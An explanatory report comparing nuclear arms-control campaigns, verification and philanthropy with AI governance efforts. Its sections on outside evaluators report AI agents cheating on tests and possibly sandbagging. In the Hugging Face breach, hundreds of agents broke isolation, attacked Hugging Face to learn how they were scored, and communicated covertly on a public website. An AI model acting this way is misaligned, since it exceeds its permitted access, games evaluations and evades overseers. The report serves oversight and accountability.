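The number of warheads worldwide has fallen since the vote, from about 15,000 in 2018 (Sauer and Reveraert) to about 12,000 now (Ploughshares, *Forty-five years of building a safer world*, 2026). But the decline comes mainly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, and there is no evidence that the treaty caused it. Meanwhile, the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals and spending more on them.

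Supporters answer that nobody expected these states to join at first. According to the political scientist Laura Considine, they reason that the treaty would create a norm against possessing nuclear weapons, which would grow stronger as more states joined. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026), who both work at ICAN, make this case on its behalf in *One Year In*. Supporters see effects in law, finance and public debate.

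Members of the new treaty accept more legal obligations than they did under the NPT. They may not threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another country station them on their territory or help anyone else acquire them, and they take on duties towards victims. These rules would matter a great deal if a country such as Germany, which hosts American nuclear bombs, joined, but they change little for a country that has never been involved with nuclear weapons. Some banks and pension funds have also stopped investing in companies that make the weapons.

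The effect on debate is the hardest to judge. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for evidence of a norm in how those who break it justify themselves. The United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would not have done if nobody had objected to them. On the day of the 2017 vote on the nuclear ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and that the treaty did not change their legal obligations. A state that persistently objects to a new rule can avoid being bound if the rule later becomes customary law. The three governments therefore took the treaty seriously enough to protect themselves, although doing so required little effort or sacrifice.

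Sauer and Reveraert describe five ways in which a state can respond to stigma.

| Response | What the state does | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Hides the weapons, or stays away when others discuss them | Israel neither confirms nor denies having them |
| Rejection | Denies that the judgement applies to it | The joint American, British and French statement of 2017 |
| Counter-stigmatisation | Presents the weapons as serving a higher purpose | Claims that deterrence keeps the peace |
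| Evasion | Blames someone else | India cites China and Pakistan, and Pakistan cites India |
| Acceptance | Changes its behaviour to rejoin the majority | None among the nuclear-armed states so far |

Nuclear-armed states responded in the first four ways long before the treaty existed. India was blaming its neighbours, and Western governments were praising deterrence, decades before ICAN began, so these responses cannot show that the treaty has increased the stigma. Better evidence would be a government, particularly one that relies on another country's nuclear weapons, changing its policy and giving the treaty as a reason.

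Sweden is the clearest recent counterexample to the theory that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would increase the stigma against these weapons. It voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO, a nuclear alliance, in 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made nuclear protection more attractive.

The treaty also fits only half of the pattern Finnemore and Sikkink describe. Well over a third of the world's states have joined or signed it, but none of the critical ones has. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 33 of Asia's 45 states are members, signatories or other supporters, but the five that have nuclear weapons all oppose the treaty. The landmine campaign won over Britain and France, whose armies could fight without mines, but both governments still believe that nothing else can do what their nuclear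 weapons do.

Some critics think a successful campaign for the treaty might weaken NATO's deterrent without affecting Russia's or North Korea's, because public shame influences democracies more than dictatorships. Sauer and Reveraert quote a former American defence official who warned that allies would seriously damage the US nuclear umbrella by joining the treaty. This objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the treaty does nothing, which so far has more evidence behind it.

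### Autonomous weapons

Stop Killer Robots is the AI campaign most like ICAN. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched it in London in 2013, and it now has more than 250 member organisations. Like ICAN, it has taken money from governments and private donors. The Future of Life Institute supported the cause with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt students and politicians.

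The campaign wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The treaty would ban those that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty.

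The campaign to ban nuclear weapons avoided this problem by going through the General Assembly, which decides by majority. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have begun to do the same, again led by Austria. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in New York. A year later its disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

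In 2023, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but they have not yet done so. The Geneva group spent its 2026 meetings on draft elements of an agreement, which it was due to present to the convention's review conference in November.

A majority of states could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers, as they did for nuclear weapons. It would bind few of the countries developing autonomous weapons. Waiting for consensus would keep those countries in the negotiations, but they could continue to delay while their armies adopt the technology. Drones that can follow a target on their own after losing contact with the operator are already in use in Ukraine.

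Stigmatising autonomous weapons is also difficult because people disagree about what counts as one. Anyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remote-controlled one, and some air-defence systems have fired automatically at incoming missiles for decades without much objection. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that putting a norm into a treaty helps it spread partly by clarifying what counts as a violation. For autonomous weapons, that definition is one of the main things governments are still arguing about.

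### Red lines and superintelligence

Other AI campaigns ask for limits on the technology itself. Three nonprofits organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which was founded with money from Coefficient Giving. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of the leading AI companies. They suggested limits such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

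The American government responded within days, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Governments still have not agreed on any red lines.

The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The institute could afford to campaign on this scale because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it a donation in 2021 then valued at about $665 million.

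More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A coalition this broad can show politicians that support for the cause is not limited to one party. It can hold together partly because the statement includes no details on who would enforce the ban or how.

No government has adopted the ban, and AI companies have continued to release more capable models. The international body that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would be far less restrictive than a ban. The rapid progress of their own systems is a simpler explanation for the proposal than the statement is.

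Campaigners against superintelligence have one advantage over ICAN because nobody yet has superintelligence to give up. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in war. But those lasers had limited military value, while governments and companies expect superintelligence to bring enormous power and wealth.

Unlike the campaign against nuclear weapons, the campaign against superintelligence also has no victims who can describe what happened to them. At the opening of the nuclear ban's review conference, Setsuko Thurlow described seeing the bombing of Hiroshima at 13 and recalled her sister and four-year-old nephew begging for water before they died, allAfrica reports. Any company can also insist that its next model falls short of the threshold, and it may not know whether that is true until after training.

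Another weakness of the two AI calls is that, despite their famous signers, no group of states has put forward a draft treaty based on either call's demand. In contrast, by the time ICAN got its vote in 2017, diplomats from Austria, Mexico and several other countries had spent years gathering support from other governments and had a treaty text ready for delegates to adopt.

### A lawsuit against the companies

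On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to halt further work on the most advanced AI models without waiting for governments to act. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has a policy of taking no money from companies or governments.

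The World Court Project also turned to judges after politicians had failed to act, but it could only seek an advisory opinion. A Californian court can order a company to stop, although it has no power over developers in China, so even a complete victory would limit only part of the industry.

The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Under California's main law on unfair competition, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that a nonprofit can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to oppose the practice, a ruling that may help Public Citizen. Judges can also refuse to use the law to settle complicated questions of economic policy that they think belong to legislators, and whether to halt frontier AI is such a question.

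The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is serious, since the companies can hardly dismiss their own leaders as alarmists. They are weaker evidence of an unfair practice, because a company that warns the public about a risk is not hiding it. Three weeks after the filing, the court has not ruled. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about the risks, and these might influence lawmakers even if the court never orders a halt.

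## Independent checks on states and companies

Most nonprofits that want to check on a government or a company have no power to compel disclosure, though a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. They can ask for access, use publicly available evidence, or grade what states and companies publish about themselves.

| Type of check | Access it needs | What it can prove | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
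| Verification under an agreement | Permission to visit sites, install instruments or read internal records | Whether a party kept a particular promise, at the places and times the agreement covers | Seismic stations near nuclear test sites; outside reviews of an AI company's logs |
| Monitoring without consent | Satellite pictures, distant seismic signals, public websites and other open sources | That something visible exists or happened, but often not what it contains or what it is for | Warhead counts; searches for AI agents' posts on public websites |
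| Public rating | Published laws and policies, often with answers to a questionnaire | What states or companies have promised and disclosed, and how they compare | The Nuclear Threat Initiative's security index; the Future of Life Institute's AI index |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency get their authority from treaties. Private groups that want to verify something from inside a state or company need an invitation, which their hosts can withdraw.

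### Seismic stations near the test sites

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report of the time. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that private scientists find out whether verification was possible.

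On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban and to improve estimates of how powerful each side's tests were. A treaty signed in 1974, which the United States had not ratified, limited tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They calculated the size of an explosion from the tremors that reached distant instruments. But some rock carries tremors better, so the same bomb could look bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Measurements close to the test site would help correct this error.

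The NRDC paid for the American work with private donations. The US government had no connection with the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*. The Soviet side was only nominally private, since the academy was a state body. The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement on 9 July 1986, in the decision *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, after a memo from the foreign minister, the defence minister and other senior officials.

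On the same day, a team from three American universities set up the first station, as Berger, Brune and colleagues describe in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. By late October, all three stations near the Soviet site were working. US officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the places chosen for their equipment in America because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The refusal made it harder to test the US government's doubts about whether anyone could verify a ban.

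At first the instruments had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, but the scientists could study earthquakes and the background vibration that might hide a small explosion. The seismologist Jonathan Berger told the Los Angeles Times (1986) in July that he was very pleased with the amount of data. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the hosts required the Americans to switch off the instruments during each test. The best evidence about small explosions came that September, when the stations recorded chemical blasts of 10 to 20 tons, thousands of times weaker than the largest test the 1974 treaty allowed.

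These results badly damaged the claim that a ban could not be checked. The Soviet Union had admitted foreign scientists with instruments to the area around its test site, which many people had assumed it would never do. The recordings also supported the seismologists' view that nearby stations could detect very small explosions, but they did not prove that monitors would catch every violation of a ban. A country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, and nobody tried to cheat during the experiment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one of the scientists, who wanted to keep a distance from the NRDC's politics, said that whether the remaining uncertainties stood in the way of a treaty was a political question.

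The effect on governments is less clear. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, but the timing does not show that one caused the other. In 1988 the governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official experiment, and in 1990 the 150-kiloton limit finally took legal effect, with on-site measurement. Throughout, Washington rejected a complete ban because it also wanted to keep testing its weapons. When the US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents still argued that nobody could verify it.

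### Counting weapons from outside

The NRDC's researchers also did work that needed nobody's permission. In *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985*, Sands, Norris and Cochran listed Soviet tests with their times, locations and seismic strength, including some that the US government had never announced. In 1987 Norris helped start the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column of warhead estimates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, now produces the column.

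Warheads are small and governments store them out of sight, so researchers at the Federation of American Scientists start with missiles, bombers and submarines, which are harder to hide. They count these from satellite pictures, official statements and budgets, estimate how many warheads each carries, and add an allowance for reserves. They then check the total against how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country has probably made.

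The estimates have no formal margin of error, but governments have occasionally published figures against which they can be checked. In 2010 the United States announced that its stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads the previous September, and the federation's estimate was 5,100. In 2021 it announced a figure of 3,750, against an estimate of 3,800. Both estimates were within about 1 per cent, but the United States discloses more than any other nuclear power, and the same method works much less well for secretive countries. The federation estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads, while other public estimates range from 75 to 400. It estimates that North Korea has assembled around 50 but may have enough material for 90.

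Outside monitoring is best at finding large construction projects. In 2021, researchers at the James Martin Center used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. Within weeks, the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami. The images showed that China was building silos, but not how many would hold missiles. The end of New START will make Russian warheads harder to count, because researchers had used the treaty's official data.

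### Grading countries and companies

Since 2012, the Nuclear Threat Initiative has worked with researchers from the Economist Group to rate countries on nuclear security. Its Nuclear Security Index scores each country from 0 to 100. The 2023 edition ranked the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material on how well they protected it from theft. The scores cover the amount of material and number of sites, the rules for guarding them, international commitments, domestic law, and risks such as corruption and political instability. A separate ranking covers protection of nuclear facilities against sabotage. In 2023 the Initiative reported for the first time that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries.

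The index measures laws and policies. Its researchers do not inspect fences or test guards, so a country with strict published rules and careless guards could outrank one with good guards and secret rules. The index gives no statistical margin of error. Experts advise on how much each factor should count, so a gap of a few points between countries may reflect those weights more than any difference in security.

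The Future of Life Institute applies a similar method to AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included the companies' answers to a survey.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies graded F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
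| Safety frameworks (rules for handling dangerous abilities) | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity) | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A C+ begins at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed the next grade by 0.02 and Anthropic by 0.04. Slightly more generous reviewers could have raised both grades, so the gap between the leaders and the three failing companies is much more informative than the leaders' exact grades.

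eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves, since they combine technical testing with governance and transparency. Information sharing also has more indicators than any other area, and a company that publishes a lot gives the reviewers more to credit elsewhere. A careful but secretive company may therefore do worse than it deserves. The institute's own position raises another objection. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence while grading companies that are trying to build it, and although outside experts give the grades, the institute decides what to ask them. A company that thinks the campaign is wrong has some reason to discount an F in existential safety.

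These objections matter less when the index compares a company's current promises with its earlier ones. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone can check that by comparing the old and new policies, whatever they think of the institute.

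### How evaluators reach the models

Third-party evaluators test an AI company's models or review its safety practices from outside the company, to try to learn what its published policies leave out. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the best known. It can test a released model much as any customer can, but it usually needs the developer's help to test a model before release or to read its full reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

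OpenAI helped METR evaluate GPT-5 in 2025. The evaluators were looking for signs that the model could escape human control, and they had to consider whether it was deliberately doing badly on their tests to appear harmless. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), they reviewed the model's reasoning, which suggested that this was unlikely, but they also found that the model had cheated many times. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

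METR was in a weaker position than the seismologists in Kazakhstan because it relied partly on what the developer told it about the system it was testing. The seismologists brought their own instruments and could calibrate them.

### The review of the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders had a chance to investigate real misconduct by AI agents. OpenAI had been running agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of them impossible to complete as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises would be scored.

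The three reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Greenblatt was on contract to METR. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The grant supports the organisation as a whole, and there is no sign that Coefficient gave it for this review. It meant that Redwood already employed someone with the right skills when OpenAI asked for the review, and did not need OpenAI as a client, though some donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies. METR took no fee either, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

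OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the exercises had encouraged the misconduct. The reviewers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies would help. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later intrusion into its own systems.

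The reviewers' first visit to OpenAI's offices was planned to last two days. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and increased the number of agent transcripts it shared from about 285 to about 1,300. The reviewers then had over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could have refused all of this, so it deserves some credit for the quality of the final report.

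The reviewers could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent. It made mistakes and often judged the agents too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the review. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In a footnote, METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its findings.

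That admission supports the critics. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since the reviewers' future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader praised the reviewers but objected to the terms of the investigation, and wanted AI companies to accept investigators with powers like those of America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another commenter thought the report was still much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

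The report contains embarrassing details that OpenAI might never have published on its own, which is good evidence that the reviewers were not simply promoting the company. But it cannot establish how serious the whole problem was, because OpenAI chose which part of the problem the reviewers saw. METR itself has proposed a fuller investigation, which would trace misconduct back to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

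Outside researchers soon discovered, without OpenAI's permission, nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts were written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the discovery in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He asked whether the company had restricted the audit and whether it had given the reviewers data about the German site. He also asked why it had not disclosed the posts if, as the researchers suggested, it had known about them by June.

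Monitoring the website did not require OpenAI's consent, and the company could not exclude the posts from the investigation because anyone could read them. But an agent's statement that it belongs to OpenAI is weak evidence of who was running it, and the posts alone cannot show what the company knew. Answering those questions requires internal records, and Blumenthal wants a law requiring independent audits.

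### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the three had disclosed.

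Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and it urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

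The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to keep some technical information from an evaluator, and an employee whose job is to talk to that evaluator can still share too much. But OpenAI both decided what counted as sensitive and judged whether its employees had broken the rules. Without details, outsiders cannot tell whether the employees leaked something serious or were usefully open with the evaluator. A description of the kind of information involved, perhaps confirmed by METR, would help outsiders judge without revealing secrets.

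The dismissals could weaken later reviews even if OpenAI's account is accurate. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. It relied on the company's researchers to explain how they had assembled the data, and thanked them for being forthcoming. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now say less, or send every question to a lawyer. This is a prediction, and nobody has reported that METR has lost access. An evaluator cannot easily tell when an employee has decided not to mention something, whereas the Americans in Kazakhstan knew when their hosts made them switch off the seismometers.

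## Gifts that do a government's work

The donors who paid for seismometers in Kazakhstan did something the American government had declined to do. In other cases, officials agree that a security task is the state's responsibility but accept private money for it because public funds would arrive too late or states cannot agree on who should pay.

A private gift toward a government's work fills a gap if it pays for part of the task that no public budget covers. It matches public money if the donor gives on condition that governments pay too. It replaces public money if a government would otherwise have paid the same amount. Donors usually intend to fill a gap, but whether they succeed depends on what the government would have done without the gift, which nobody can observe.

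### Grants for Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear scientists lost much of their income. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010) describes salaries of $50 or $100 a month that often went unpaid, and fears that desperate weapons experts would sell their knowledge to hostile states.

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for an International Science Foundation to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. It began with emergency grants of $500 to more than 20,000 people, which was five to ten months' pay at the salaries Carnegie quotes. Applicants had to have published three articles in leading journals in the previous five years. This rule let the foundation choose quickly and kept local officials from giving the money to friends. Larger research grants followed, and the Russian government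 later paid part of their cost. The foundation closed in 1996.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create a centre in Moscow that would give weapons scientists civilian work, but it did not open until 1994. By then, Soros's foundation had been paying scientists for about a year.

The publication rule favoured open researchers. Warhead designers worked in secret and published little, so the scientists who most worried Western governments were among the least likely to qualify. Soros's grants therefore did more for Russian science than for non-proliferation, and the closed nuclear cities were still in trouble when the foundation shut. Carnegie reports that the director of a weapons centre in Snezhinsk, one of those cities, killed himself in 1996 because he could not pay his staff.

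Late in the decade, the US Department of Energy began its own programme for these cities, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, to move weapons workers into commercial businesses. Carnegie gave about $768,000 in all to a small nonprofit that claimed credit for the idea and lobbied Congress to keep the programme going. These grants helped save it from cancellation once. The programme created few jobs, and government auditors found in 2001 that it had spent most of its money in the United States. It ended in 2003 when Washington and Moscow could not agree on liability for the American work, a legal dispute that no private donor could settle.

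Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks such programmes were well worth the money, because few secrets or materials seem to have left the Russian sites. But Elena Sokova, a Russian-born expert on non-proliferation, doubts that the designers would have sold their knowledge to rogue states anyway. We would expect few leaks whether Hecker or Sokova is right, so the good outcome is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

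### Uranium near Belgrade

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) opened in January 2001, after Ted Turner pledged $250 million over five years. Turner and Sam Nunn wanted it to reduce nuclear dangers directly as well as urge governments to do so. Turner died in 2026, and NTI now raises money from other funders, including Coefficient Giving and Carnegie, according to NTI's *Meeting the Moment* (2026).

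A study that preceded NTI's launch had identified the Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, outside Belgrade, as a site where a private body might help. The institute held about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in unused reactor fuel, about one and a half times the amount that the IAEA assumes could be made into a bomb. The fuel was only weakly radioactive, so thieves could have handled it safely, and few armed guards protected it.

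*Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003) reconstructs from interviews how the uranium left Vinca. NTI first considered dealing with the site on its own and asked a company about inspecting the material. Debra Cagan, a State Department official with her own plan for the site, told NTI to stay away. In July 2001 she called back to ask NTI for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week.

Cagan needed the money because Yugoslavia would not give up the valuable fresh fuel unless somebody also helped with its spent fuel, more than two tons of radioactive waste in a decaying pool. The spent fuel was mainly a safety problem. American programmes paid to secure material that could be used in weapons, and Cagan said they had no authority to clean up anything else. Turner first asked why the government could not pay. Nunn explained, and the board agreed to the gift.

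Some State Department officials disliked having a private organisation in the deal. Their negotiators went to Belgrade in February 2002 with orders not to mention NTI's money. They offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel, and the talks failed after two days. Days later Laura Holgate, a veteran of the Nunn-Lugar programme who now worked for NTI, met the same Serbian minister, pledged the $5 million and reached an agreement in principle with him.

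Little else changed between the two meetings, so the comparison is good evidence that the gift mattered. The comparison is slightly flawed, though, because American officials had told the Yugoslavs the previous August about a package that included NTI's money. The minister may have refused $700,000 because he knew more was available.

The State Department did not want a transfer of bomb material to depend formally on a private gift, so the United States and NTI negotiated separate agreements with Yugoslavia. NTI offered to let the department spend the $5 million. The department declined, so NTI paid the IAEA to manage the work, and the agency added about $2 million of its own. On 22 August 2002, the uranium travelled to Belgrade airport with 1,200 guards and two decoy convoys, then flew to Russia. UPI (2002) reported that the State Department contributed nearly $3 million and called NTI's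 donation "key to the project's success".

The work that the pledge was meant to fund took much longer. A year after the flight, the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of the combined $7 million, and a donors' conference that the Americans had promised had not taken place. The last spent fuel left Serbia in 2010. NTI credited the American, Serbian and Russian governments, the IAEA and other donors for the operation.

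American law may not have prevented the government from paying. The State Department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which financed much of the operation, can set aside any other provision of law. Officials told Bleek afterwards that the fund could have paid for the spent fuel, but that doing so might have upset Congress, used up the fund's small budget and led other countries to expect the same. One official thought the government could certainly have done the job alone, but probably not in time. NTI therefore paid for work that officials were unwilling to fund quickly themselves.

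### A bank for reactor fuel

NTI's largest project of this kind grew out of concern about countries that did not yet have bomb material. Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a weapon, but the machines that produce it can also enrich uranium to weapons grade. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a reason, or an excuse, to build these machines. An international reserve that guaranteed the fuel would weaken that excuse.

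Governments had discussed shared fuel facilities for decades without building one. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), the investor Warren Buffett, who advised NTI, had told Nunn to bring him "a big idea". Nunn proposed a fuel bank that the IAEA would own. Opening it with enough uranium to reload a large reactor three times would cost about $150 million.

Buffett agreed to give $50 million through NTI if one or more IAEA member states contributed $100 million, or uranium of equal value, and the agency approved the bank. Nunn had suggested that states match the gift dollar for dollar, but Buffett insisted that they give twice as much because he wanted governments to do more than praise the idea. The offer, which Nunn announced in Vienna on 19 September 2006, would lapse after two years.

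A condition like this can make a contribution worth more than its own amount. A state that gives $10 million to an ordinary appeal adds only that sum, and the project may still fail. But if states have already promised $90 million towards Buffett's target, the next $10 million also releases his $50 million and completes the funding. The deadline stops each government from waiting for the others to go first.

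| Donor | Date of pledge | Pledged | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI, with Buffett's money | September 2006 | $50 million | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $49.54 million | $49.54 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | Up to €24.4 million (about $32 million) | €22.8 million |
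| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million | $10 million |

Kazakhstan later added $400,000, and an association of nuclear transport companies gave €10,000, according to NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*. Donors delivered almost everything they promised, which is unusual for international pledges.

When Buffett's original deadline arrived in September 2008, states had promised only about $65 million. NucNet reported that he gave them another year, and Kuwait's pledge completed the match six months after the original date. He extended the offer three times, each time after NTI's staff persuaded him that there was progress. If he had kept to the first deadline, the bank would have failed because it was $35 million short. But governments that expect an extension have less reason to hurry, so the next donor to set a deadline may find it harder to convince them that it is firm.

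The IAEA took longer to approve the bank. Some members suspected it was meant to make poorer countries give up their right to enrich uranium. The agency's staff answered that states using the bank would keep that right. The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Two NTI officials had credentials for the meeting but listened from an empty office elsewhere in the building, because some governments thought a private group was intruding on government business.

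Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site. It signed an agreement with the IAEA in 2015, paid for the building and charges the agency one euro a year. The building opened in August 2017. According to the IAEA, the bank received its first uranium on 17 October 2019 and the last of its 90 tons that December, thirteen years after Buffett's offer.

No state is known to have drawn on the reserve. The plant's operator said that nobody had asked for fuel since 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Holgate argued before the bank opened that this would not matter, because its purpose is to reassure. The bank would succeed if a country abandoned plans for enrichment because the bank exists, and then bought all its fuel commercially.

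Such a success would be hard to identify. The United Arab Emirates has renounced enrichment, but it had donated to the bank and already favoured relying on the market, so its decision is weak evidence that the bank changed anything. The rules also limit which countries the bank can reassure. A buyer must have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved inspection issue before the agency's board. Iran, whose enrichment programme had made the idea seem urgent, would have failed that test for most of the past two decades. The conditional gift was a very good way to raise money for a fuel bank, but that does not show that the world needed one.

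### Shared funds for AI

In AI, private donors and governments have mostly pooled money for research and data. The largest fund is Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 to pay for AI "public goods". Fortune (2025) reported an initial $400 million from the French government, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, and other states, foundations and companies, including Google and Salesforce. The partners hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

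It is unclear how much of the $400 million the backers have paid, or what form the money takes. Fortune called it an endowment, which a foundation normally invests so that it can spend the returns, but the MacArthur Foundation, one of the backers, called it an initial investment. Current AI is also only partly a security project. Its priorities include better datasets for health care and education, which governments commonly fund but which have little to do with controlling dangerous systems.

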